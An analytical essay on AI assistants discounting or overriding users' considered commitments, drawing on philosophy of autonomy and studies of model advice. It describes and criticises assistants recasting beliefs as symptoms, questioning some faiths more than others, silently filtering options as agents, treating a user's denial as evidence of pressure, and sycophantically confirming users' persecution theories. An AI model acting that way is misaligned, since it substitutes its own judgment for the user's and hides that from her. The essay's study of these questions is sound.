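# When AI systems override people's considered commitments in the name of their authentic values

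## What it means to override a commitment for the sake of someone's real values

People ask AI assistants for advice on careers, marriage, faith and family, and increasingly have them carry out tasks. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, described a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against systems that follow instructions extremely literally. A system that instead tries to serve a person's values needs some view of what those values are.

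Sometimes a person states a firm religious, political or lifestyle commitment, and there are signs that other people pressed it on her. An AI assistant may then treat the commitment as a product of that pressure and give it less weight than she does, in the name of what it takes to be her real values. This can help a person whom others control, but it can also replace her convictions with a machine's guess. Developers publish rules on how assistants should treat users' wishes, and researchers have begun to measure what assistants do, but both efforts depend on distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "real" values.

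### An invented case

In an invented case, a 27-year-old engineer belongs to a strict religious community and will soon marry. She asks an assistant to help her plan to leave work after the wedding, including when to give notice, how to hand over her projects, and how the couple can live on one income. She writes that she has thought it through and that this is the life she wants. The assistant can also draw on her earlier conversations. In several, she searched for engineering jobs, and in one she mentioned that her father had threatened to cut her off, without saying why.

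Gabriel's paper distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, and in the engineer's case they differ. Her instruction, which a designer might want the assistant simply to follow, is to write the plan. Her revealed preferences, which an observer infers from her behaviour, might include continuing her career, since she keeps looking at jobs. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. Her interests are what is good for her by some objective measure, such as financial security, whether or not she cares about it.

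Behaviour is no more reliable than speech as a guide to someone's real values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that putting career ahead of relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. The same holds for putting marriage ahead of a career. The engineer's job searches might express doubt about the plan, or the engineer might have wanted a better post for the months before the wedding. Social pressure affects speech too, because people often say what their group expects. Edelman and colleagues also warn that an assistant that tries to infer "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto what a person does.

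A conflict between the signals also doesn't show that one of them is false. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe human preferences as layered. Immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values coexist and can conflict. The engineer could already miss her work and still mean what she says.

### Commitments, pressure and paternalism

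A considered commitment is a lasting value or way of life that a person has thought about, avows and organises choices around. Someone who has been vegetarian for ten years and plans meals and travel accordingly has such a commitment, and a sudden craving for bacon does not cancel it. London and Heidari (2023) express this contrast mathematically in *Beneficent Intelligence*. *Q* is the set of lives open to a person, and *v* is a function that rates each life by her informed, considered values. It gives a separate rating for each thing she cares about, so she may be unable to rank some lives against each other. One life beats another if it rates at least as high on everything and higher on something, and *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of lives in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats. London and Heidari hold that an interaction that changes her options from *Q* to *Q*′ is permissible only if, for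 every life *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), *Q*′ contains some life *b*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*).

The condition protects the engineer's plan if leaving work is among the best lives by her own considered values, *v*. Passing preferences are represented by a different function, *u*, and are not protected. Much of the dispute about her is therefore over whether her statement expresses *v* or *u*, which the formula cannot determine.

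Authentic values are those said to be truly a person's own, rather than the result of pressure, error or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) summarises an influential account by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a desire is a person's own if they endorse it, meaning that they wholeheartedly want it to be the desire that moves them to act. A smoker who hates his craving, for example, does not endorse it.

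A coerced preference is one that a person states or holds because others threaten, penalize or control them, like a tenant's "preference" not to complain after the landlord has hinted at eviction. For London and Heidari, coercion involves force or a threat to make someone worse off, by a party with no independent right to do so. A threat to withdraw resources the person depends on can qualify. If the engineer's father told her to give up work or lose his support, that looks like coercion, but even this plainest sign of pressure in her history needs interpreting. She earns a salary and may not need his money, and he could reply that it is his to give. Losing her family might frighten her far more than losing the money.

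An adaptive preference forms when a person has few options and comes to want only what is available, even if nobody has threatened them. The standard illustration, from the theorist Jon Elster, is a fox who finds that he cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* includes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who regarded her husband's violence as painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. The engineer does not fit the pattern neatly, because she already has the career she proposes to give up. But if no married woman in her community works, she may have stopped wanting to combine a career with marriage because she saw no way to have both.

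Idealisation means replacing what a person now wants with what she would want if better informed, more reflective or freer. Under idealisation, a patient who refuses an operation because he overestimates its risk would count as wanting it. Gabriel grants that this may bring a system closer to people's authentic preferences, but the system must then apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, and somebody has to choose the filter. Edelman and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask what counts as "full information". In the engineer's case, the answer depends on what the filter removes. She would be the same woman without the fear her father's threat causes, but it is doubtful that the preferences left after removing the influence of her upbringing would be hers at all.

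According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic when it limits someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values. John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism. The man speaks only Japanese, so nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he knows and still wishes to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

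Under this definition, an act is not an override if the person has consented to it. London and Heidari give the example of someone who, while sober, installs software to block the messages she tends to send when drunk. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, likewise distinguish guidance that users authorise to align their actions with their higher goals from goals that others define or enforce for them. They add that rejecting paternalism does not commit anyone to satisfying every preference. The engineer asked for a plan but did not authorise anyone to hold her to a career.

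The engineer's case is awkward because an assistant acting for her authentic values need not claim to know what is good for her, only what she herself values. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls paternalism internal when it measures a person's judgments against her own evaluative outlook, including her "true" or "ideal" self, and external when the standard lies wholly outside her. Internal paternalism is sometimes plainly right. In a case that London and Heidari adapt, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly steps onto the downtown train. The other drags him off. London and Heidari accept this because the friend knows what the traveller would choose, the traveller is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and the rescue is only a small imposition on him. An assistant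 talking with the engineer would rarely lack time to tell her what it knows, and it is unclear what she would choose.

### Disagreeing, asking, discounting and overriding

An assistant could respond to the engineer in four ways that are easy to confuse. It disagrees with her when it gives reasons against the plan, for example that one income leaves the couple exposed if her husband falls ill. It asks when it poses a question, such as whether her father's threat affects her decision, and lets her answer guide what it does next. It discounts her commitment when it gives it less weight because of how it believes she acquired it. It might, for instance, fill half of the plan with routes back into engineering that she never requested. It overrides her commitment when it acts or advises against it based on a judgment about what she really values, such as by drafting a request for unpaid leave instead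 of the resignation letter because it believes she does not truly want to stop working.

Disagreement and override can lead to the same recommendation, but disagreement rests on claims about the plan, while override rests on a theory about the person who made it. She can answer a worry about living on one income with facts about savings. She has much less to say to the suggestion that her sincerity is an effect of pressure, because her protests can always be treated as further effects of that pressure.

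*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on how people receive disagreement. In the study, 121 adults in the United States and Britain completed a standard values questionnaire and then considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. One recommended the option that best fit the participant's values, as measured by the questionnaire, and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons she cared about less. The third used her values to argue for the opposite option. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the third adviser most often, in 40% of choices. On new tasks, they were less willing to let an adviser act on their behalf than to consult one, rejecting every adviser in 38% of choices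 compared with 12%.

So people may welcome being contradicted on their own terms while refusing to delegate the decision. But the study did not test a situation like the engineer's. The researchers inferred the "favoured" option from questionnaire scores. Participants had not announced a decision, let alone built a life around it, and no adviser suggested that their values were not their own.

Discounting is harder to notice than open disagreement because it can happen through the order of the options or what the assistant leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on paternalism counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. Asking is more respectful, but it can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research in which the wording and order of questions changed the preferences people expressed, so an assistant that opens with the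 father's threat may produce some of the doubt it then finds.

### Where a value came from and where it stands now

Discounting a value relies on a story about its origin, meaning who taught it to the person and what rewards or punishments came with it. The value's present standing is separate, and depends on whether she endorses it on reflection, understands what she gives up for it, and would keep it if she could freely drop it. For example, someone can inherit a faith as a child and make it her own at thirty, or choose a profession freely and stay in it at fifty only out of fear.

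The fact that the engineer learned her religious commitment from her community does not by itself show that the commitment is not hers. Nearly every value has social causes. The philosopher Annette Baier described persons as heirs to the people who formed and cared for them. The engineer's love of her work presumably has social causes too, perhaps a teacher or a university department that prized ambition. An assistant that discounted her religious commitment merely because her community taught it to her would have to discount her professional ambition for the same reason, and would soon have none of her values left to serve.

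The origin of a value still has some importance. Accounts that rely on present endorsement face a regress, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy. If oppression can shape a desire, it can also shape the reflection by which a person approves that desire, and any further reflection is open to the same suspicion. Some philosophers therefore make a person's history part of the test. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the problem is covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. By that standard, a value that the engineer can trace to her parents and discuss openly is less suspect than one that depends on her not seeing where it came from.

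Philosophers disagree about cases like the engineer's. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion restricts their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value it as a sign of modesty and superior standing. Narayan would count an adult's choice as autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or someone literally coerces her. Marina Oshana holds that severe enough external constraints destroy autonomy, because the person no longer has real power over the direction of her life. In the engineer's case, Narayan's test would depend on what her father actually threatened, while Oshana's would depend on how much control she would keep once she had no salary. One objection to a view as demanding as Oshana's is that if a free and rational decision to live under other people's authority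 can never count as autonomous, the word covers only the ways of life that one political outlook finds acceptable.

### Two mistakes and three positions

An assistant can go wrong with the engineer by overriding a commitment that is her own. She chose a religious life knowing what it involved and asked for practical help, but the assistant gave her a plan for a different life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with the assistant Claude can disempower its users, holds that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them. It also notes that adults sometimes enter relationships of deference voluntarily, and does not treat deference as a problem in itself.

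The opposite mistake is entrenchment, which means making a coerced or adaptive preference harder to leave by repeatedly acting on it. Each piece of help may be small, such as a resignation letter one week and a household budget the next. Kanwal and Tran cite findings that suggest these steps add up because people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their first preference was weak or uncertain, and because past investment makes them persist in a failing course. If the engineer begins to doubt the plan a year later, she may have no income and may depend on the very people who pressed her into it.

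Her replies may not show which mistake the assistant has made. Sharma and colleagues observe that a person's authentic values are usually not directly visible in a transcript, and a polite thank-you could come from a contented believer or a frightened daughter. When the evidence is this weak, a rule that makes one mistake rarer will tend to make the other more common.

There are three competing positions on what the assistant should do. The first is that it should consider how people came to their stated commitments and give less weight to those that seem to result from coercion or a lack of options. The second, the deference default, is that it should take stated commitments at face value unless it has specific evidence against doing so. The third, an intermediate position, is that it should use questions and information to help people examine their commitments, and then act on what they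 decide.

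## How assistants discount commitments, and what has been measured

An assistant can discount a commitment in at least five ways, usually in a polite reply that looks useful. Research on the five is very uneven, with good evidence on whether assistants treat different religions alike and almost none on how an assistant responds when a user denies being under pressure.

### Turning a belief into a symptom

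Suppose a 34-year-old man writes that he has taken a vow of celibacy in his church after two years of preparation, and asks for help explaining it to old friends. The assistant replies that sharing this must feel vulnerable, that people often step back from relationships after being hurt, and that a therapist could help him explore what intimacy means to him. It then drafts a message telling his friends that he is taking some time for himself.

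In its reply, the assistant first treats a statement about what he believes as a report of how he feels. It then supplies a psychological need that would explain the feeling, safety from rejection, and offers another way to meet that need. The reply leaves out the reason he gave, that God calls him to this life, so friends who read the draft will never learn it. Because the assistant never disputed his theology, he has no argument to answer.

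Language models, the systems behind AI assistants, readily use therapeutic language. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared their relationship advice with the advice people gave one another in an online community. The models used phrases of empathy and validation at more than 100 times the community's rate. Community members told people they could leave a partner, while the models' replies referred to what everyone deserves and, in one example, suggested couples counselling and a talk about boundaries. This finding is about style, though, and the reply suggesting counselling favoured the existing commitment, because it presupposed that the relationship would continue.

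*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice on changing religion, contains clearer instances. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether the attraction came from theological doubts or from "dissatisfaction that might have other sources". Another reply discouraged a user from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses on the ground that the needs behind the interest "can often be met elsewhere", which is almost word for word the third step. The researchers chose these replies as illustrations, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

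A person sometimes needs a psychological explanation. If the man had written that he took his vow a week after a painful divorce and had not slept since, asking about his state of mind would be ordinary care. In the invented case, the assistant had no such sign and assumed an injury he had not mentioned.

### Questioning some commitments and not others

Two students each ask an assistant for help telling their parents about a decision. One has given up flying after friends drew her into a climate group, and the other has given up dating after friends drew him into a conservative church. The assistant writes her a warm, confident letter, but asks him whether his friends would still accept him if he changed his mind.

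His question and her letter are both reasonable, but the two commitments have the same kind of social origin, and the assistant asked about that origin in only one case. Neither student can detect the unequal treatment, because it shows only when the two conversations are compared. The assistant may be reacting to which movement seems normal, much as people tend to find their own values in other people's "true selves".

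Researchers can detect this discounting by sending matched requests, as Israelsen and colleagues did for religion in May 2026. In each request, a simulated user says they have belonged to one religion all their life but now feel drawn to another, and asks for the model's thoughts. The requests covered all 182 possible switches among 14 groups: Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Sunni and Shiite Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jews, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The researchers sent them to 20 models from eight families and collected 3,640 responses. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral.

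Two measures summarise each model. Let *J*(*r*) be its average score when users propose to join religion *r*, *L*(*r*) its average score when they propose to leave it, and *R* the number of religions. Then

Support = (1/*R*) Σ [*J*(*r*) + *L*(*r*) − 8]

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) Σ |*J*(*r*) − *L*(*r*)|

The 8 is twice the neutral score, so a model that stayed neutral throughout would have a support of zero. A model that scored 6 on every request would have a support of 4 and an asymmetry of 0, because it encourages every change equally. If a model scored 6 for joining some religion and 2 for leaving it, that religion would add nothing to its support and 4 to the sum behind its asymmetry. Israelsen and colleagues are concerned about asymmetry and take no position on how much support is right. They regard a model as coherent whether it challenges every change or affirms every change.

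All 20 models were more favourable to joining Catholicism than to leaving it, and more favourable to leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than to joining them. The odds that a model would encourage leaving were 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower. For atheism, also compared with Catholicism, the odds were 103% higher for leaving and 17% lower for joining. On average, the models also treated Bahá'ís and Sikhs favourably and agnostics unfavourably.

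The models disfavoured both atheists and Jehovah's Witnesses, but in different ways. They tended to encourage people both to become atheists and to leave atheism, with more encouragement for leaving, while they discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses. These results do not fit the suspicion that assistants built by secular companies talk people out of religion. For nine of the 14 groups, the models did not agree closely enough for the researchers to report a common direction.

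On average, Anthropic's three models discouraged changes of faith, whatever the direction, and the other developers' models encouraged them. xAI's Grok 4.20 had by far the highest asymmetry. For every religion, more than a fifth of its replies fell at the strong ends of the scale (1, 2, 6 or 7). The models differed sharply on Buddhism, with Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 among those that disfavoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly in favour. The religions involved accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores, the model answering for about 15%, and the way particular models treated particular religions for another 21%. The researchers infer that later training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, probably matters as well as the text the model first learned from.

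One pair of replies from Grok 4.20 shows discounting by origin. Grok told both a Catholic drawn to Buddhism and a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism to take time and examine their motives. But it told the Catholic that many people who make this move are reacting to boredom, scandals or a rigid upbringing, while it suggested to the Buddhist that the pull might be "what Christians call grace", which would make it a response to God.

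The study's users are thinking of changing their faith, whereas the engineer wants to keep hers. This makes the scores hard to read as a measure of discounting, because every user has both a lifelong affiliation and a new attraction. A reply that discourages the change gives less weight to the attraction, and one that encourages it gives less weight to the affiliation. "Feeling drawn" is also weaker than a considered commitment. The researchers did test a version in which the user had already decided, using three models and four groups. The scores changed, but the groups' relative positions stayed roughly the same.

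GPT 5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Six people checked a sample of 28 responses, and the judge came within one point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. This is good agreement on a small sample, but the instructions described the task as detecting bias, which may have influenced both the judge's scores and the people's.

The hardest limitation to remove is that there are real differences between religions. Some do not seek converts, and some make leaving very hard. GPT 5.4 warned a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about shunning and pressure to conform, then asked whether the user was drawn "by truth, or by certainty and belonging". The warning counts as disagreement because it is a claim about the group that the user can check, whereas the question is about the user's motives. A single score on a seven-point scale combines the two, so the disadvantage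 of the Jehovah's Witnesses may partly reflect accurate information that a good adviser would also give.

### Leaving out the person's own tradition

A woman mentions to an assistant that she is a practising Muslim, that her father has died, and that she had not visited him for a year. She asks how to make peace with that. The assistant suggests keeping a journal, writing him a letter and finding a grief counsellor. It does not mention praying for him, giving to charity in his name or talking to an imam.

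Each suggestion is sound, and the assistant has not criticised her faith. But it has answered her as it would anyone who felt guilty after a death, and treated her religion as background. If this happens every time she asks for advice, she gradually stops using her tradition to make decisions, even though she still belongs to it.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, measured how often models bring up religion unprompted. They asked 27 models 150 questions on subjects such as infidelity, addiction, forgiveness and the loss of a child. The questions did not mention religion, but a religious perspective could have helped answer them. A reply passed if it referred to any religion, religious leader or religious practice, and even meditation counted. The mean pass rate was 0.084, or about one reply in twelve.

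The researchers also surveyed 1,125 adults in the United States and collected 11,250 ratings. Participants imagined each question coming up between two ordinary people and rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reported that on grief and loss, people expected religion 59% of the time and models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethics.

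Part of that gap comes from how the researchers built the test. They began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which human expectations and model behaviour differed most, so the 0.084 describes questions on which models were already known to fall short. The rate in everyday advice could be higher. The scoring was also not perfectly consistent. One reply that the researchers print as an example of complete silence on religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which arguably meets their own standard.

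Wingate and colleagues conclude that models raise religion more readily in abstract questions about death or truth than in practical ones about grief or marriage, but their results do not consistently support this. Elsewhere in the paper, they report higher rates for grief and loss than for ethics and the meaning of life, and the figures in Axios are consistent with this. The safer conclusion is that models rarely mentioned religion on any theme. Across the full pool of 343 questions, mentions were also only weakly correlated with whether people expected them (0.257, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

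The researchers suspect that training incentives and safety policies favour secular, therapeutic or procedural advice, and they do not interpret the results as anti-religious bias. They note that the behaviour guidelines of OpenAI and Anthropic hardly mention religion. The results should also be applied to discounting with caution, because the users in the benchmark never said they were religious, so a secular answer did not discount any commitment they had stated. The grieving woman did say she was religious, but Wingate and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether models adapt to users like her.

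Evidence from financial advice suggests that mentioning religion can greatly change how assistants frame their advice. For *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write emails from financial advisers to clients about buying shares, a house or life insurance. They described each adviser and each client as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion, and collected 432 emails in mid-2025. Only 12% to 18% were free of religious framing, depending on the model and the decision. When only the adviser's religion was given, the emails framed the advice through that faith in 21 of 27 combinations. When neither person's religion was given, the emails did not mention religion.

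The high rate is less surprising than it sounds, because religion was the only personal detail in the prompts and Khan and colleagues counted nearly any religious wording as bias. Still, a model that leaves religion out of one answer may fill another with it in response to a single word. That would not necessarily help the grieving woman, because an assistant that gave her the views of a generic Muslim would still not have considered her own.

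### Filtering options before the person sees them

An assistant that carries out tasks as an agent can discount a commitment without saying so. Suppose a man asks an agent to find him a flat within walking distance of his synagogue, because he does not drive on the Sabbath. In earlier messages he complained that his parents were strict about this. The agent searches, ranks the results and sends him five flats. Four are across town, and he concludes that his neighbourhood has few suitable flats.

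A small change in weight is enough to produce that list. Suppose the agent scores each flat out of 10 for location and for price, then takes a weighted average. Flat A is near the synagogue and scores 10 for location and 4 for price. Flat B is far away and cheap, and scores 0 and 9. If location counts for half, A beats B by 7 to 4.5. If the agent decides that the Sabbath rule is mostly his parents' and lets location count for a fifth, B beats A by 7.2 to 5.2. But a man who will not drive on the Sabbath was never willing to trade distance against rent. He could have objected if the agent had argued for the change, but he can't object to losing Flat A because he never sees it.

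The nearest measurement concerns advice that the user can see. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on how well they support users' control over their own lives. One of its six parts, Avoid Value Manipulation, contains 500 messages from simulated users who hold a very unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit. For instance, a user who cares about palindromic numbers might have to choose between a salary of $52,425 and a larger one. This part tests whether the model accepts the value and helps, or steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. Each reply starts with 10 points, and a grading model deducts points for faults in the reply.

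The average score was 41.6% of the available points, with higher scores meaning more respect for the user's value. Meta's models averaged 56.2%, xAI's 50.2% and Anthropic's 23.3%, the lowest of any developer. A reply can lose points for a partial fault, so these scores are not rates of manipulation. The researchers also read samples themselves and found that models generally went along with the strange values. They considered this the area in which models supported users best.

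Anthropic's models ranked last on one part of the benchmark but first on another, which tests whether a model leaves important decisions to the user. They averaged 60.7% on that test, compared with 30.3% for Meta's models and 21.4% for xAI's. An assistant can evidently leave a decision to the user and still promote its own view of what is worth wanting.

It is uncertain how far this applies to religion or politics. Sturgeon and colleagues chose arbitrary values, partly to avoid any clash with law or company policy, and people don't organise their lives around things like palindromes. A model may treat such a value as a joke or a mistake and correct it, yet respect a monk's vow of poverty. It could also accept the arbitrary value and try to correct the vow. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and among those from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newer ones tended to score higher.

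Finding a hidden filter requires sending the same request under two identities. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) used this method to test four models' negotiation advice for otherwise equivalent male and female job candidates. The models recommended higher salaries to the men. They put flexibility, caregiving and well-being first for women, and pay, advancement and mobility first for men. A woman who receives such a list cannot tell that a man would have received a different one. The study concerns assumptions about gender, but an agent that treats a stated commitment as doubtful could reorder options in the same way.

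### Treating a denial as a sign of pressure

Suppose the assistant asks the engineer whether her father's threat affects her decision to leave work. She says the threat was about something else and that she had decided long before it. The assistant replies that people in controlling families often find it hard to recognise control, and that it will keep the plan flexible until she feels safe to reconsider.

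This is the most damaging of the five routes because it also prevents her from correcting the others. If she objects to a therapeutic explanation, an unfair question or a missing option, the assistant can count her objection against her too.

The reasoning also fails on elementary probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 users in the engineer's position are under pressure. When asked, 14 of those 20 deny it and 6 admit it. Of the other 80, 76 deny it and 4 say yes, perhaps because they misread the question. In all, 90 users deny being under pressure, and 14 of them are, so a denial should lower the assistant's estimate from 20% to about 16%. The denial is weak evidence because most people under pressure also deny it. An admission would raise the estimate to 60%, since 6 of the 10 users who say yes are under pressure.

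A denial can be evidence of pressure if people under pressure deny it more often than people who are free. This could happen if the engineer knows her father reads her messages. But then an admission would have to lower the assistant's estimate that she is under pressure, because the average of its estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal its estimate before asking. An assistant that becomes more suspicious whatever she replies has made an error and learns nothing by asking.

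None of the tests described so far could detect this. Israelsen and colleagues, Wingate and colleagues, and Sturgeon and colleagues each sent a model a single message and scored the reply, so their simulated users had no chance to deny anything.

In a study of Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues found groups of real conversations in which the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were targeting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users built theories that every new event seemed to support. The users supplied these theories and the assistant went along with them, which is a form of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with the people they talk to). This differs from imposing a theory on someone who rejects it, but it shows that an assistant can sustain an account of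 hidden control that no evidence could refute.

### Rates in real conversations

The same study gives the best available figures on how often conversations put people's own values at risk. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgments to the assistant, or hand it actions that ought to express the user's own values.

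Severe cases were rare. The danger of false belief was severe in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the other two dangers was severe in fewer than that but more than one in 10,000. With moderate cases included, at least one of the three dangers appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. So the risk is concentrated in the areas where people are most likely to discuss a marriage, a faith or a way of life.

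Since transcripts seldom show which values are authentic, the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm, meaning how much judgment the user had handed over. To count cases in which the harm had actually happened, they had to judge authenticity, and they relied on signs such as regret. For example, a user might send a message that the assistant had written and then complain that it did not sound like them. Using such signs, they found actions that departed from the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, and no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. Regret is an imperfect sign because people sometimes regret things they fully meant, and they may adopt someone else's view without ever regretting it or reporting it. The researchers think their figures are probably underestimates.

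The study measures something slightly different from discounting, since its ratings for value judgments rise when a user keeps asking the assistant what is right. The engineer does not ask for a verdict on her plan. If an assistant quietly filled half of it with ways back to work, the study might well rate the conversation as one in which she had kept her authority. In the closest cases in the data, the assistant called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they themselves believed about love or commitment. Those users had generally asked for such a judgment, and few pushed back.

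*Values in the Wild* (2025), another study of real conversations with Claude, directly examined how the assistant responded to values that users expressed. Claude usually supported these values, but it acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6% of cases, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. It disproportionately resisted users who voiced values such as rule-breaking and moral nihilism, which are not typical of considered commitments. Discounting is more likely to be found among the reframed cases. But reframing also includes much ordinary help, such as affirming what a person cares about and adding a consideration they had missed, and the 6.6% might not include values that Claude ignored.

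### Politics and ways of life

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) contains the most relevant measure for political views. One of its categories is user invalidation, meaning language that dismisses or delegitimises the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement, such as putting the user's words in scare quotes. The company wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had one of its own models grade the replies. It reported that user invalidation was rare, without giving a separate figure, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

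This is mildly reassuring about open contempt but less informative about discounting, because the example prompts are mostly questions about policy and culture, some of them heated. A user who asks why the government will not close the border is expressing an opinion, rather than a political commitment like that of a user who has spent ten years organising for a party and wants help moving to a cheaper town to do it full time. An assistant could answer the first user impartially and still suggest to the second that she is burnt out.

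Dilemmas about marriage and work are closer to the engineer's situation. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, presented as coming from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and he compared the ratings with each country's average answers to related survey questions. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was widest on women's careers after marriage, at 1.85 points, and on arranged marriage, at 1.78. It was almost zero on a conflict between religion and career.

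In the dilemma about women's careers, the woman wants to keep her career, so a model that encouraged her was supporting her stated wish. The wide gap there doesn't show that an assistant would resist the engineer's plan to stop working. If the model had moved its advice towards the average opinion in the woman's country, Jeripity Venkata would have recorded a smaller gap, but the model would have discounted her own view in favour of her neighbours'. The negotiation advice in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* leans the other way, towards caregiving for women. Together, the two studies give no basis for predicting how an assistant would respond to a woman who has decided to leave work for her family.

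None of the studies discussed here tests whether an assistant honours a settled commitment that a user has announced, such as to homemaking, a diet, celibacy or communal living. None of them isolates discounting either. A test that did would keep the commitment and the request the same and change only the history behind them. In one version, the engineer would have come to her faith alone at 25. In another, she would have grown up in it, and in a third, she would say that her father had threatened to cut her off if she kept working. Researchers could then compare how much of each plan served her decision.

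The closest test so far is a small part of the rewording check by Israelsen and colleagues, in which some users added that their families would support whatever they chose. Removing this one possible source of pressure did not greatly change how the models treated the different religions. There is solid evidence that assistants respond unequally to matched requests about changing religion, but the explanation that they do so because of a theory about where a person's values came from is, for now, inferred from a handful of quoted replies. The version of the engineer's case with the threatening father would be the most informative to test, because an assistant that ignored her history in that case might also fail her.

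## The case for looking behind what people say they value

If the engineer's assistant took her entirely at her word, it would handle her resignation letter the same way whether or not her father had made his threat. Several groups of philosophers would call that a mistake. They argue that pressure and deprivation change what people want as well as what they do, so the commitment an assistant helps someone carry out may itself be a result of pressure. Some philosophers also offer a method for working out what a person would want without that pressure.

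### Wanting less because less is on offer

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people can unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have. The process operates "behind the back" of the person, in a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Wanting something unobtainable is uncomfortable, and losing the desire ends the discomfort. The fox in the fable goes off the grapes he cannot reach without learning anything about them. If he had tasted some and found them sour, his new preference would rest on a fact about the grapes. His actual preference depends only on the height of the vine, so it is poor evidence of whether the grapes are worth having.

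The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply a similar thought to whole lives. They ask whether satisfaction shows that someone is living well, given that it may come from lifelong habituation. One of Sen's examples is a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Sen regarded the widows as the more deprived group, but only 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

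Satisfaction is evidence of a good life only to the extent that it would be missing from a bad one. If people who expect little say they are content whatever happens to them, an adviser who relies on what they say will conclude that the most deprived need the least help. For example, Vasanti accepted her husband's violence as part of a woman's lot, but that is no reason to think the violence did her little harm.

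People can be content while seriously deprived, but it does not follow that their values belong to someone else. An assistant could accept that the engineer's faith is wholly her own and still not take her cheerful tone as proof that she will manage without a salary.

Other philosophers argue that the norms people absorb can distort their desires even when they have plenty of options. Ann Cudd uses the term "deformed desires" for cases where oppressed people come to want the things that oppress them. Paul Benson gives the example of a successful, well-liked eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance because she feels bad about not having the right look. She has many other ways to spend her time, but she has absorbed a standard that ties her worth to her looks.

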